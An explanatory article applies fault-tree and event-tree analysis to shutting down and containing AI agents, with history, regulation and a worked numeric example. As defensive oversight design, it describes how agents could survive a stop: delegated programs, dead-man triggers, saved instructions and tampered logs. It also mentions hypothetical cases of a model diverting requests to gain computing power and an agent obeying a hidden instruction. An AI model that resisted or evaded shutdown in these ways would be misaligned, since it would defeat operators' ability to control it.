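# Fault-tree and event-tree analysis of AI shutdown and incident containment

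## Shutdown, containment and the two kinds of tree

Fault-tree analysis and event-tree analysis are methods that reliability engineers use to work out, with branching diagrams, how a complicated system can fail and how likely each kind of failure is. Engineers developed them through work on missiles and nuclear reactors, where the worst accidents are too rare for anyone to learn their frequency by counting. The same methods can show how an emergency stop might fail when an operator tries to halt an AI system that has begun to do something dangerous. An event tree follows the attempt forward from the event that triggered it. A fault tree starts with one failure, such as a stop command that has no effect, and works back to its causes.

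### What stopping an AI system involves

Stopping an AI system can mean shutdown or containment. *Shutdown* means ending all of the system's running activity, including any processes it has started. *Containment* means limiting what the system can reach or affect, whether or not it keeps running. An operator who revokes a system's passwords and blocks its network traffic has contained it, though the model may still be running. Ending the main process achieves neither shutdown nor containment if the system has already launched a job on a rented server that still holds a valid key.

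Cutting the power to one server in a large AI service stops only the copy of the model running there. The service runs many copies on many machines, often in more than one data centre, and the software that keeps it available will usually start a new copy when one fails. An agent, meaning a model that carries out long tasks by using tools, may also have open sessions with other companies' services, access keys that work from any machine, and programs it started that can keep running without it.

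The same difficulty appears in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, a September 2026 article on the devices that companies are building instead of a plug. Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials that the agent would need to continue. In the terms above, the halt is an attempt at shutdown, and the credential block is containment to back it up. Salesforce itself is the source of the claim that the order holds against an agent that tries to evade it. The closest thing to a real plug is a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that run only with a valid authorisation. According to the think tank, existing versions of this technology would need hardening, and the countries with access to such chips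 would have to agree to build it into all of them.

An emergency stop is a sequence of steps, each with its own parts. Somebody or something has to detect the danger, decide to act, execute the stop, verify it and make it hold. Fault trees and event trees both suit a problem with this structure. A building with a fire alarm and a sprinkler can show how they work.

### The event tree

A hypothetical small warehouse has a smoke alarm that rings in the caretaker's flat and ceiling sprinkler heads that open when they get hot, whether or not the alarm has rung. All the numbers for this warehouse are invented.

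An *event tree* starts from an *initiating event*, which requires a response, and branches forward on whether each response succeeds or fails. Here the initiating event is a fire. Each safeguard needs one number, its *probability of failure on demand*, which is the chance that it does not work when needed. This differs from how often the device breaks, because an alarm with a flat battery does no harm until there is a fire. We assume that the alarm fails in 4 out of 100 fires and the sprinkler in 1.5 out of 100.

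*ETMA* (Abdelghany, Ahmad and colleagues, 2020), a report on software for drawing such trees, gives the two rules for calculating the probabilities. The branches at each point must cover every possibility without overlapping, so their probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. The warehouse tree has four paths.

| Alarm | Sprinkler | Share of fires (invented figures) | Outcome |
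|---|---|---|---|
| rings | works | 0.96 × 0.985 = 0.9456 | small fire, help on the way |
| rings | fails | 0.96 × 0.015 = 0.0144 | fire grows until the fire brigade comes |
| silent | works | 0.04 × 0.985 = 0.0394 | fire goes out with nobody there |
| silent | fails | 0.04 × 0.015 = 0.0006 | warehouse burns down |

If the warehouse has a fire once in ten years, it burns down 0.1 × 0.0006 = 0.00006 times a year, or about once in 17,000 years. The 0.015 in the last row should be the chance that the sprinkler fails *given that the alarm has already failed*. Using the same 0.015 in both rows to get this figure assumes that the alarm's failure makes no difference to the sprinkler, which may well be false.

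Each extra component with two states doubles the number of possible paths in a tree of this kind. Abdelghany and colleagues analyse the equipment that isolates a faulty power line, which has six components and therefore 64 paths. If the sensor that should detect the fault has failed, nothing after it gets a signal, so the 32 paths that begin with a failed sensor reduce to one. Pruning of this sort leaves 11 paths. The warehouse tree allows no pruning, because the sprinkler does not need the alarm to trigger it. In an AI service where a monitor has to page a member of staff before anyone can act, a missed detection would end the path at once.

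### The fault tree

The event tree took the sprinkler's 0.015 as given. A *fault tree* is the way to find out where such a number comes from. It starts from one failure, the *top event*, and works back to its causes. The analyst asks what could directly bring the top event about, then asks the same of each answer, and stops at causes that need no further breaking down. Those are the *basic events*. For the sprinkler, again with invented probabilities, the tree might look like this:

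```
No water reaches the fire                 OR
 ├─ control valve left shut               0.01
 ├─ sprinkler heads blocked               0.004
 └─ no water supply                       AND
     ├─ no pressure in the street main    0.02
     └─ backup pump does not start        0.05
```

The words on the right are gates. The event above an *OR gate* happens if at least one of the events below it happens, while the event above an *AND gate* happens only if all of them do. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga, 2021) describes a third common gate, which requires at least a stated number of the events below it, such as two failed seals out of three.

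For an AND gate, multiply the probabilities, provided that the events are independent, meaning that one of them happening does not change the chance of the other. The water supply therefore fails with probability 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. For an OR gate, it is easiest to work out the chance that nothing goes wrong and subtract it from 1:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

With the three inputs of the sprinkler tree, this is 1 − 0.99 × 0.996 × 0.999 = 0.01495. Adding the three probabilities gives 0.015. The sum is too high because it counts twice the occasions when two causes are present together, but the error is small when the probabilities are small. It grows with larger probabilities. For example, two independent causes with a probability of 0.5 each add up to 1, while the true probability that at least one is present is 0.75.

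A fault tree is useful even before anyone assigns probabilities, because it yields the *minimal cut sets*. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be if any of them were removed. The sprinkler has three: the shut valve, the blocked heads, and the dry main together with the dead pump. A shut valve plus blocked heads is not minimal, because either alone is enough.

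Small sets deserve attention first. In an example that Jimenez-Roa and colleagues take from a NASA handbook, the seal on a container can fail through one pair of events or through any of three sets of four events. If every basic event has a probability of one in a thousand, the pair contributes one in a million to the probability of failure. The three larger sets together contribute about three in a trillion, so money for improving the seal should go to the pair.

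Cut sets also help prevent an arithmetic mistake. The same basic event often appears in more than one branch, which makes gate-by-gate calculation give the wrong answer. An early example appears in Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, a 1960s document on the safety of nuclear missiles. The top event in the example happens if A and B happen together, if B happens, or if C happens. Adding up the branches gives P(A)P(B) + P(B) + P(C). But B is enough by itself, so the combination of A and B adds nothing, and the answer is P(B) + P(C). Here the mistake overstates the risk. When the shared event is under an AND gate, or in two safeguards on the same path of an event tree, the mistake understates the risk, as the warehouse example will show.

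### How the two fit together

Each branch point of an event tree can be the top event of a fault tree. In the warehouse example, the sprinkler's fault tree supplies the 0.015 for the second branch point, and a separate tree covering the alarm's battery, its wiring and the bell in the caretaker's flat would supply the 0.04. The event tree shows the order of the response, while the fault trees show why each step might fail.

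Setting them side by side also shows what the safeguards share. Suppose that the alarm runs on mains electricity with no battery, and that all of its failures come from power cuts. The backup pump is electric too, so on the path where the alarm is silent, the pump has no power and the water supply fails whenever the street main does, with probability 0.02 instead of 0.001. The chance of a sprinkler failure on that path rises to 1 − 0.99 × 0.996 × 0.98, or about 0.034. The probability that a fire burns down the warehouse is now 0.04 × 0.034, or about 0.0013, which is more than twice the figure in the table, even though no component has become less reliable. Engineers call it common-cause failure when several safeguards fail for one shared reason.

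Before drawing either tree, the analyst has to decide where the system ends. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the manual of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, illustrates this with a telephone. If the problem is that nobody hears the bell at the far end of the house, the system is little more than the telephone on the desk. If the problem is static on the line, the system also includes the wiring. The analyst also has to decide how small the parts at the bottom of the tree should be. For a calculation, the handbook suggests stopping at components with available failure data.

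For an AI shutdown, the outer boundary is the harder choice. An analyst who draws it around the company's own machines leaves out every program the agent started on other people's machines, and may then calculate a small probability that the stop command fails. Every gate in that tree could be correct, but the tree would not cover shutdown, which by definition includes stopping those programs.

### From missile silos to the Reactor Safety Study

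Fault trees came before event trees. Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson of Bell Telephone Laboratories with inventing them while working with A. Mearns on the launch control system of the US Air Force's Minuteman nuclear missile. The Air Force wanted to know how likely a missile was to launch without an order. Bell Laboratories delivered its study in September 1962, and Boeing reprinted parts of it in the plan for its own analysis of a later version of the missile system.

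The Bell engineers introduced the idea with a household hot-water tank. The tank bursts if the relief valve fails (A) and one of three faults leaves the gas burning: the temperature sensor does not trigger the controller (B), the controller does not act on the gas valve (C), or the gas valve does not close (D). They wrote this as F = A · (B + C + D), where F is the burst, · means AND and + means OR. They also pointed out that the order of the failures matters, which the formula does not show. If the relief valve still works when the gas sticks on, water floods the basement, somebody notices, and the tank gets repaired. A burst is therefore more likely if the relief valve fails first and nobody notices.

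The engineers calculated how much this matters. If two faults occur at the same low rate, and an alarm leads to the instant repair of one of them whenever it comes first, the chance that both are ever present together falls by about half. A plain AND gate cannot represent that ordering, so the engineers had to calculate its effect separately. They wrote that their probability figures were "not sacred", and warned that people tend to trust a definite number once it exists and forget how weak the basis for it was. They valued the figures chiefly for showing where the critical weaknesses lay.

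*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) reports that someone early in the Apollo programme calculated the probability of sending astronauts to the moon and bringing them back safely. The result was so low that NASA gave up quantitative risk analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), known as WASH-1400, combined the two kinds of tree. A 1957 government study had put an upper limit on the damage a reactor accident could do, but did not try to estimate how probable one was. WASH-1400 set out to estimate both. No commercial reactor had ever melted its core, so the probability could not be calculated from past meltdowns. The analysts used event trees to lay out how an accident could unfold and fault trees to estimate the chance that each safety system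 would fail, then combined the results into an overall frequency. Using the trees together to estimate how often accidents occur and how bad they are is now known as *probabilistic risk assessment*. WASH-1400 was the first such assessment, and according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, no regulatory report had ever met a harsher reception.

The Commission responded by appointing a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that they could not tell whether the accident probabilities in WASH-1400 were too high or too low, but were sure that the error bounds were, in general, "greatly understated". They blamed thin data, questionable statistics and the study's inability to quantify common-cause failures. Some of the study's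 other faults would make the estimates too high, such as giving no credit for what resourceful operators might improvise during an accident.

There was little dispute on the main point. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Norman Rasmussen, who had led the study, agreed about the uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* set the group's findings beside earlier critiques by the electricity industry's research institute. It took a much more favorable view of reactors, concluding that the average risk in WASH-1400 was most likely 12 times too high, but it also found that the error bars were 13 times too small.

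Lewis and colleagues still judged fault-tree and event-tree analysis sound and wanted the Commission to use it more. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anybody could apply it well enough to improve much on what operating experience already showed. The years that reactors had run without a core melt set an upper limit on the probability of one, and he doubted that the analysis could give high confidence that the probability was well below that limit. The *Fault Tree Handbook* of 1981 was partly a response to the group's recommendation. By then, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had led the nuclear industry to take up probabilistic risk assessment in earnest.

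The group named two limits that better data would not remove. First, nobody can prove that a tree is complete, so any result stays open to revision when someone thinks of another way to fail. Second, yes-or-no branches fit badly where things happen by degrees. The group's examples included valves, which can leak without being either open or shut, and fires, which vary in how serious they are and how early people put them out. The warehouse tree has this second defect because it has a single branch for "a fire".

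Lewis and colleagues thought analysts with poor data could still make more modest use of the trees, finding the routes by which an accident could happen and sometimes putting an upper or lower bound on a probability they cannot estimate. The analysts should then state the limits of what they know, and nobody should press them to quantify the rest.

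## Writing the shutdown procedure down as stages

The analyst's first task is to break the shutdown plan into stages and give each one a *success criterion*, a stated condition that the stage must meet within a time limit to count as having worked. An analyst cannot draw either kind of tree from a plan that reads "if an agent becomes dangerous, staff will shut it down", because it doesn't specify who has to notice the danger, how quickly anybody must act, or what has to be true before staff may call the agent shut down.

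The criterion needs a time limit because a late stop can be worthless. Without a limit, halting an agent two hours after it has sent a customer database to a stranger would count as a success. The limit also roughly addresses a complaint from the Reactor Safety Study's reviewers that yes-or-no branches fit badly where things happen by degrees. With a limit of 40 minutes, a stop at minute 41 is a failure, even if it did nearly as much good as a stop at minute 39. Whoever sets the limit should record the reason for it, so that later readers can tell whether it is a hard deadline or just a round number.

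### The running example

The example from here on is an invented company that sells a service in which AI agents carry out long tasks for customers. It runs the agents in two data-centre regions. An AI monitor reads what the agents do and pages on-call staff when something looks dangerous. For illustration, the service has four dangerous incidents a year, each with one hour between the first dangerous act and lasting harm. The first dangerous act might be an agent logging in to another firm's server with a stolen password, and the lasting harm might come when it has copied out data that nobody can get back.

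### Detect, decide, execute, verify, hold

The monitor is responsible for the *Detect* stage, and needs a record of what the agents are doing and a working way to reach a person. In *Safe AI Evaluation*, a paper on testing AI systems without letting them do harm, Lu (2026) recommends that the monitor collect its records through a one-way channel and write nothing to storage that the agent can read. An agent that learns it is being watched may change its behaviour. The stage succeeds when a page reaches the person on call within the limit. The clock starts at the first dangerous act, even if the monitor has not noticed it, so slow detection leaves less time for the other stages.

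The *decide* stage belongs to the person who gets the page, or to software permitted to act on its own. The person needs the authority to order a stop and a written threshold for doing so. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early framework for restricting or withdrawing AI models already in use, suggests automatic action where a human would be too slow, for instance when somebody is copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It also cites Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on the production line call a halt.

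One of their invented cases shows why the authority to order a shutdown has to be settled beforehand. Between one and two in the morning, a model starts giving answers unrelated to the questions. An automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential customers, and the security team finishes its analysis by five. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, but the team's leader orders a full shutdown alone, as the playbook allows. If the playbook had required an executive's approval, the team would have had to wake one first. Even so, an analysis that lasts until five would come far too late given the illustrative hour in the running example.

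In the tree, this stage succeeds only if somebody orders the stop in time. Even a well-reasoned decision to wait counts as a failure, because the tree starts from an incident that required a stop.

The stop software carries out the *execute* stage. It needs a control path to every machine involved, enough privileges to overrule the agent, and a list of what the agent has started. Japan's AI Safety Institute, in *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), recommends a separate, higher-privilege control interface that keeps working when the AI system behaves abnormally. The criterion for this stage must describe the state of the agent rather than the command, so "the stop command returned no error" is not sufficient.

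*Verify* means checking whether the stop worked. The checker needs its own evidence, because stop software that has overlooked a process will also leave that process out of its report. The checker succeeds if its answer is correct, even if the answer is that something is still running. Staff can try again if they learn that the stop failed, but after a false all-clear they wouldn't know they needed to.

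*Hold* means that the stop lasts. Software that keeps a service available may start a new copy of the agent within minutes, a scheduled task may run overnight, or an engineer under pressure from customers may turn everything back on. O'Brien and colleagues note that service contracts can create such pressure by guaranteeing customers a minimum uptime, and they advise developers to include emergency exceptions in those contracts. Holding requires blocking automatic restarts and naming a person who must approve any restart.

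Each stage must begin exactly where the previous one ends. If a page reaches a phone whose owner is asleep, the analyst could classify the failure under detection or decision. Either works if the analyst classifies every such case the same way. In the running example, detection ends when the page arrives, so an unanswered page counts as a decision failure.

### Where the published schemes differ

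O'Brien and colleagues divide a response into four stages: preparation; monitoring and analysis; execution; and recovery and follow-up. The AI Safety Institute takes its four phases from computer security guidance by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST): preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activities. Lu offers design patterns instead of a timeline, but most of them correspond to a stage.

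| Stage | O'Brien and colleagues | AI Safety Institute | Lu |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the incident | preparation | preparation | records of all work that agents start or delegate |
| detect | monitoring and analysis | detection and analysis | silent monitoring |
| decide | first part of execution | no phase of its own | stopping conditions set in advance |
| execute | execution | containment, eradication and recovery | coordinated shutdown |
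| verify | no phase of its own | no phase of its own | independent verifier |
| hold | approval before re-deployment | no phase of its own | schedules and saved instructions disabled, checks before restart |

Both four-part schemes include preparation, but the five stages leave it out because an event tree starts when the incident does. Anything staff did or neglected to do beforehand appears in the fault trees as a cause. For example, an out-of-date phone list would be a basic event under a failure to detect or decide.

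The decision is harder to find as a separate stage. O'Brien and colleagues define execution as the decision to apply a restriction together with everything that follows from it. Treating that as one stage would hide the difference between a stop that nobody ordered and a stop that did not work, which need quite different remedies. The AI Safety Institute rates systems on two scales, observability (how far staff can see what the AI is doing) and controllability (how far they can limit its effects). Combining the two scales gives four cases, much like the four paths of the warehouse tree, but none covers a person who sees the danger, could stop it, and does not. In the institute's longer-term vision, an AI called an "Incident Judge" would infer the cause and choose the smallest sufficient containment. That would move the decision from a person to a machine, which could also choose wrongly or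 too late.

Verification is the clearest gap. O'Brien and colleagues list execution steps that run from alerting partners and judging severity to applying the restriction and setting up fallback systems, but these include no separate check that the restriction took effect. They do ask for extensive testing much later, before a repaired model goes back into service.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), from the Fraunhofer research institute in Germany, sorts its assessment catalogue by qualities such as fairness, reliability, and autonomy and control. It doesn't give a sequence of steps for an emergency, but its assessment procedure is still a useful model. For each area of risk, the assessor sets objectives and the criteria for meeting them before examining the measures the developer has taken. A company should likewise write the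 success criteria for a shutdown before it builds the stop command. If it writes them afterward, it will be tempted to describe whatever the command happens to do.

### What "stopped" has to mean

Lu's paper contains the most exact account of a finished shutdown. An agent may have handed work to another agent, scheduled a task for later, or launched a program that runs without it. A check on the agent alone would miss all of these. Lu's verifier looks for running processes and pending tasks and confirms that the agent's access permissions are gone. That gives three conditions, and something independent of the agent must check all of them:

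1. No process runs that belongs to the agent or that the agent started, directly or through others.
2. No task waits in a queue, on a schedule or behind a trigger.
3. No permission that the agent held or passed on still works.

Stopping an agent can itself set off some pending tasks. In Lu's example, a program waits for a regular signal from the agent and starts a task when the signal ceases. Killing the agent first would start the task. The stop software has to disable the trigger before it ends the agent, so the order of operations is part of the procedure. If a service depends on the agent and cannot lapse, a trusted replacement has to take over before the agent is stopped.

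Saved material, such as instructions in shared memory or a changed configuration file, can also restart the work after every process has ended. Other agents may already have read the instructions and acted on them. Lu proposes that the stop software disable anything that could restart the work, and that staff review any saved material they intend to reuse before allowing a restart.

The checker can detect that a process is still running or that a key still works without understanding what the agent was trying to achieve. Lu calls this the asymmetry between solving a problem and verifying a condition, and concedes that it does not extend to every safety property. This asymmetry is the main reason to expect that fairly simple software could check the shutdown of a very capable system.

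The checker can confirm only what its evidence covers. To find everything an agent has started, the company needs a register of delegated tasks and their permissions, kept where the agent cannot alter it. If the register is missing entries, the checker can approve an incomplete stop, and the stop software may have to interrupt unrelated work to be sure of catching the right tasks. Lu also warns against making the stop wait for the checker. In an emergency the stop comes first, and the checker then looks for anything left active.

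Harm may have occurred even when all three conditions are met. Shutdown affects only activity the operator still controls and cannot recall data the agent has already sent to another organisation. The success criterion for execution therefore needs its time limit even if it defines "stopped" perfectly.

### How much to stop

Staff may not want to stop everything. O'Brien and colleagues list restrictions in order of increasing severity: blocking particular users, limiting the number of requests, removing features, forbidding certain uses and shutting the model down. Shutdown can mean taking the model off the market, cutting power to the part of the data centre that hosts it, destroying the model, or forbidding its return until it passes an independent review. For an agent that has begun to act dangerously, staff have four practical options.

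*Throttling* slows the agent down. Suppose the agent needs 3,000 more requests to copy a database. Cutting its rate from 60 requests a minute to 6 would extend the time it needs from 50 minutes to more than eight hours, which gives staff time to think. Throttling does little when a single request is enough to cause harm, as when an agent is about to publish a stolen key.

*Cutting off access to tools and the network* is containment. It lets staff examine what the model was doing, but it does not stop programs the agent has already placed on other machines.

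*Suspending a capability* means withdrawing one thing the system can do, such as running code, while the rest of the service continues. The AI Safety Institute favours such narrow measures, and fears that staff who cannot locate a fault will shut down far more than they need to. In one of its hypothetical cases, a production-planning agent reads a report containing a hidden instruction and orders an unauthorised shipment. An automatic control blocks the order and isolates that piece of processing while other operations continue. This works if a person or an automated system can quickly identify which capability is involved in the danger.

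*Full shutdown* needs the least diagnosis but causes the most disruption. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries the loss of a model could cause deaths or serious economic damage, so they want customers with safety-critical uses to have a fallback ready. The fallback may also be unsafe, so in their night-time case the developer refuses to switch to an earlier model until it knows whether that model could behave the same way.

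Two of their cases also show how narrower measures can fail. In the first, attackers use a leaked model to get past another model's safety filters. The company considers keeping the service open for a few approved customers but decides against it because the attackers might break into those customers' accounts. In the night-time case, the few customers who keep their access still get unrelated answers to about 15% of their requests, because the model itself is diverting those requests to gain computing power. Blocking users does much less against a model that causes the trouble itself than against people who misuse one.

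Starting with the mildest measure and escalating takes time, because each step up requires a fresh look at the evidence, another decision and another command. If one round takes 25 minutes, an invented figure, a third round would end after the illustrative hour is over. The first order has to be sufficient, so the company in the running example uses a single stop order. The order disables any triggers the company knows of, cuts the agent's network access and permissions, and then ends the agent's processes in both regions. Narrower measures remain available for incidents that leave more time.

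### The criteria for the running example

All the times in this table are illustrative, and the minutes count from the first dangerous act.

| Stage | Who or what acts | What it needs | Success criterion | Limit (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| detect | AI monitor | record of agents' actions, working pager | a page naming the agent reaches the on-call engineer | minute 10 |
| decide | on-call engineer | written threshold, authority to act alone | the engineer orders the stop | minute 30 |
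| execute | stop software | control path to both regions, register of what the agent started | no process runs, no task waits and no permission works, in either region or elsewhere | minute 40 |
| verify | separate checker | its own access to process lists, queues and permission records | the checker reports correctly whether all three conditions hold | minute 50 |
| hold | restart block and named reviewer | control over automatic restarts and new permissions | nothing that the stop ended returns without the reviewer's approval | 24 hours after verification |

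The *time available* is the time between the page and the point at which harm can no longer be prevented. If the monitor only just meets its illustrative limit, the time available is 50 minutes. The engineer cannot use all of it to decide, because the stop software and the checker also need time to run. The last ten minutes are for a second stop command if the checker finds something still running, with no time left to check whether that command worked. A company that finds this too tight could automate part of the decision or speed up the monitor.

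The words "or elsewhere" in the third row extend the criterion to programs on other people's machines. The company therefore has to keep a register of these programs or admit that it cannot tell whether it has met the criterion.

Limiting the hold to a fixed period also lets the analyst count successes. "The agent stays stopped" has no end date, so nobody could ever record that it had succeeded. The reviewer's approval is still necessary after the period ends.

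### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, explain that Articles 9 to 15 apply mainly to providers of high-risk systems, a class that includes certain uses in biometric identification, education, migration and recruitment. Separate duties apply to general-purpose models. An agent service does not fall under Article 14 just because its agents are powerful.

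If another firm builds a recruitment tool on top of the service, Article 14 does apply to the tool, and the duty falls on the firm that built it. Punzi and colleagues worry that such firms will struggle to get the technical information they need from the model's developer. Shutdown would be difficult too, because a stop button can halt the firm's own tool, but the firm may be unable to stop, or even see, what runs on the developer's machines.

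Article 14 deals with a person who watches the system and can interrupt it, so it touches on detection, decision and execution, but it sets no time limit for any of them. Its closest equivalent to a success criterion is a "safe state", which it does not define for an agent with tasks on other companies' servers. It does not provide for an independent check or a hold.

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that deals with shutdown directly. The draft text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated ten days earlier, covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would have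 to issue rules within 90 days of enactment, requiring each such company to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

- stop inference, which is the computation that produces a model's outputs
- end users' access
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down

The department would also consider requiring graded measures, including throttling, disabling a capability, suspension, shutdown and reverting to an earlier version. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident, such as sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of the four actions. Violations would cost up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for the emergency provisions.

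Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) lists several AI safety groups among its supporters and notes the Trump administration's argument that heavy restrictions could make American AI less competitive. A rival proposal, the Frontier Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

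Lieu and Moran's bill requires more verification than Article 14 or either of the four-part schemes. A company that receives an order must confirm that it has complied, and the department must then check by audit, telemetry, inspection or other forensic review. But the text before the U.S. House of Representatives does not define "shut down", so the inspectors would have no criterion to check against. Stopping inference would not stop a program that no longer needs the model, and ending users' access would not revoke the agent's own keys. The department would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, twice as long as for the binding rules.

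The bill barely covers detection. A company must report an incident once it becomes aware of it, but the bill does not require the company to detect incidents. Nor would a company have to stop anything on its own initiative, unless the department's rules added such a duty. A government order could not make up for this in a fast incident, because the Secretary must first determine that a covered incident has occurred and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. If lasting harm were one hour away, the illustrative figure in the running example, the order would almost certainly come too late. The company would have to rely on the capability it already had and the people allowed to use it.

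The bill's only deadline for acting on an order is "as soon as practicable", and it does not require companies to test the stop before it is needed. It also excuses a violation that results from a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, that could excuse a company whose stop command failed in a real emergency. For the hold stage, an order stays in force while the company asks for reconsideration, but the bill does not specify how long an order lasts or what the company must show before it restarts the system.

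The bill also covers only incidents that happen outside "structured testing". The break-in that prompted the bill began inside an OpenAI test of an unreleased model, so Broadband Breakfast questions whether the bill would cover a similar incident.

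## Building the event tree from first dangerous act to confirmed stop

Once every stage has a success criterion, the analyst can build the event tree by choosing one initiating event, putting the stages in time order, branching at each stage, pruning the branches that cannot occur, naming the end states, and multiplying the probabilities along each path.

### Drawing the branches

*Event Tree Analysis (ETA)*, a short guide from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, suggests starting from the first significant deviation from normal operation and specifying what happens, where and when. For the invented agent service, the initiating event is the first act by an agent, in either region, that will lead to lasting harm within an hour unless somebody stops it. "An agent misbehaves" would be too loose, because it would cover both an agent that wastes a customer's money and one that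 steals a database, which need different responses.

The stages are detect, decide, execute and verify, in the order they should happen. NTNU warns that it can be hard to say which safeguard acts first, but here the order is fixed because each stage needs the result of the one before it. This first tree leaves out the hold stage. Adding it could only lower the share of incidents that end well.

At each stage the analyst asks a yes-or-no question, worded so that "yes" means the stage worked. Four such questions give 16 paths, but most make no sense. A missed detection ends the response, so the eight paths that begin with one become a single path. The four paths on which the engineer gets a page but orders no stop also become one, as do the two on which the stop command fails, leaving five paths in all.

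The analyst should write down the assumption behind each of these cuts. The first cut is valid only if no outsider would notice the agent and warn the company in time. If customers sometimes do, the undetected path needs another branch. Abdelghany and colleagues also describe a narrower cut, which removes one stage from a path and keeps the later ones. It would suit a rule that lets software stop an agent without asking anybody. The path no longer includes a decision stage, but the stop command can still fail and the checker can still miss something.

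Each remaining path needs a named end state. *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), current guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, calls for analysts to define the end states before working out the sequences, and to specify what counts as safe and stable. In the running example, only one of the five end states is acceptable. The other four stay separate because they need different remedies.

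### The tree for the running example

All the figures in this tree are illustrative.

```
First dangerous act
 ├─ not detected               0.20   UNDETECTED                      0.200
 └─ detected                   0.80
     ├─ no stop ordered        0.10   DETECTED, NOT STOPPED IN TIME   0.080
     └─ stop ordered           0.90
         ├─ command fails      0.02   ORDERED BUT NOT EXECUTED        0.014
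         └─ command works      0.98
             ├─ copy missed    0.15   STOPPED INCOMPLETELY            0.106
             └─ none missed    0.85   CONTAINED                       0.600
```

The 0.02 comes from a fault tree for the stop command, and the 0.10 from an analysis of how on-call staff behave.

Execution succeeds only if nothing belonging to the agent still runs anywhere, but nobody can know this until the checker has looked. The tree therefore splits this criterion between its last two stages. The execute branch covers whether the stop command works on the processes that the stop software tracks. The verify branch covers a copy that survives because the software did not track it. If the checker finds the copy, staff are assumed to stop it within the last ten minutes of the illustrative hour. If the checker misses it, the agent carries on. The 0.15 is the chance that both a copy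 survives and the checker misses it.

Multiplying along the path, as for the warehouse fire, gives the number of contained incidents a year:

4 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.85 ≈ 2.4

At the illustrative rate of four incidents a year, the company would on average contain about 2.4 and fail to contain about 1.6. In a year with exactly four incidents, the chance of containing all four is 0.6⁴, or about 13%, if the outcomes are independent.

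### Every probability depends on the path before it

As with the sprinkler in the warehouse, each number in the tree has to be the probability of failure given everything that has already happened on that path. The 0.15 applies only to incidents in which the monitor detected the problem, the engineer acted on it and the stop command reached its target, and these may differ from incidents in general. NTNU acknowledges that such conditional probabilities are not always easy to find.

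Suppose, again with invented figures, that the monitor and the checker read the same activity log. In one incident in ten, the log is so incomplete that both miss everything. In the others, the checker fails with probability 0.15. The checker's branch should still use 0.15, because the monitor has already missed the incidents with a bad log and they never reach the checker. The probability of containment therefore stays at 0.600. An engineer who tests the checker on a sample of all incidents will find a failure rate of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.235, and using that figure in the tree would wrongly lower the probability of containment to 0.540.

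In the warehouse, a shared cause made the worst outcome more likely, because the building burned down only if both safeguards failed. Containing an agent requires every stage to work, so for given failure rates, containment fails less often when the failures occur in the same incidents than when they are spread over many. This doesn't justify a shared log, because if the agent tampers with the log after the page has gone out, the checker will do worse on this path than its test results suggest.

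### Changing one stage at a time

The main use of the tree is to compare improvements. The analyst changes one probability, leaves the rest alone and multiplies again. Here are the results for the running example, all illustrative:

| Change | Share contained | Contained per year, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.600 | 2.40 |
| the stop command never fails | 0.612 | 2.45 |
| the engineer always orders the stop in time | 0.666 | 2.67 |
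| the monitor misses half as many incidents | 0.675 | 2.70 |
| the checker never misses a running copy | 0.706 | 2.82 |
| the monitor misses nothing | 0.750 | 3.00 |

With these numbers, halving the missed detections would let a company contain about six more incidents in 20 years. A company focused on whether its kill switch works would instead spend its money on the stop command, and would contain about one more in the same period.

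Making a stage perfect divides the share of contained incidents by that stage's chance of success. Improving the stop command can therefore raise that share by at most a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%, while improving verification can raise it by up to a factor of 1/0.85, or about 18%.

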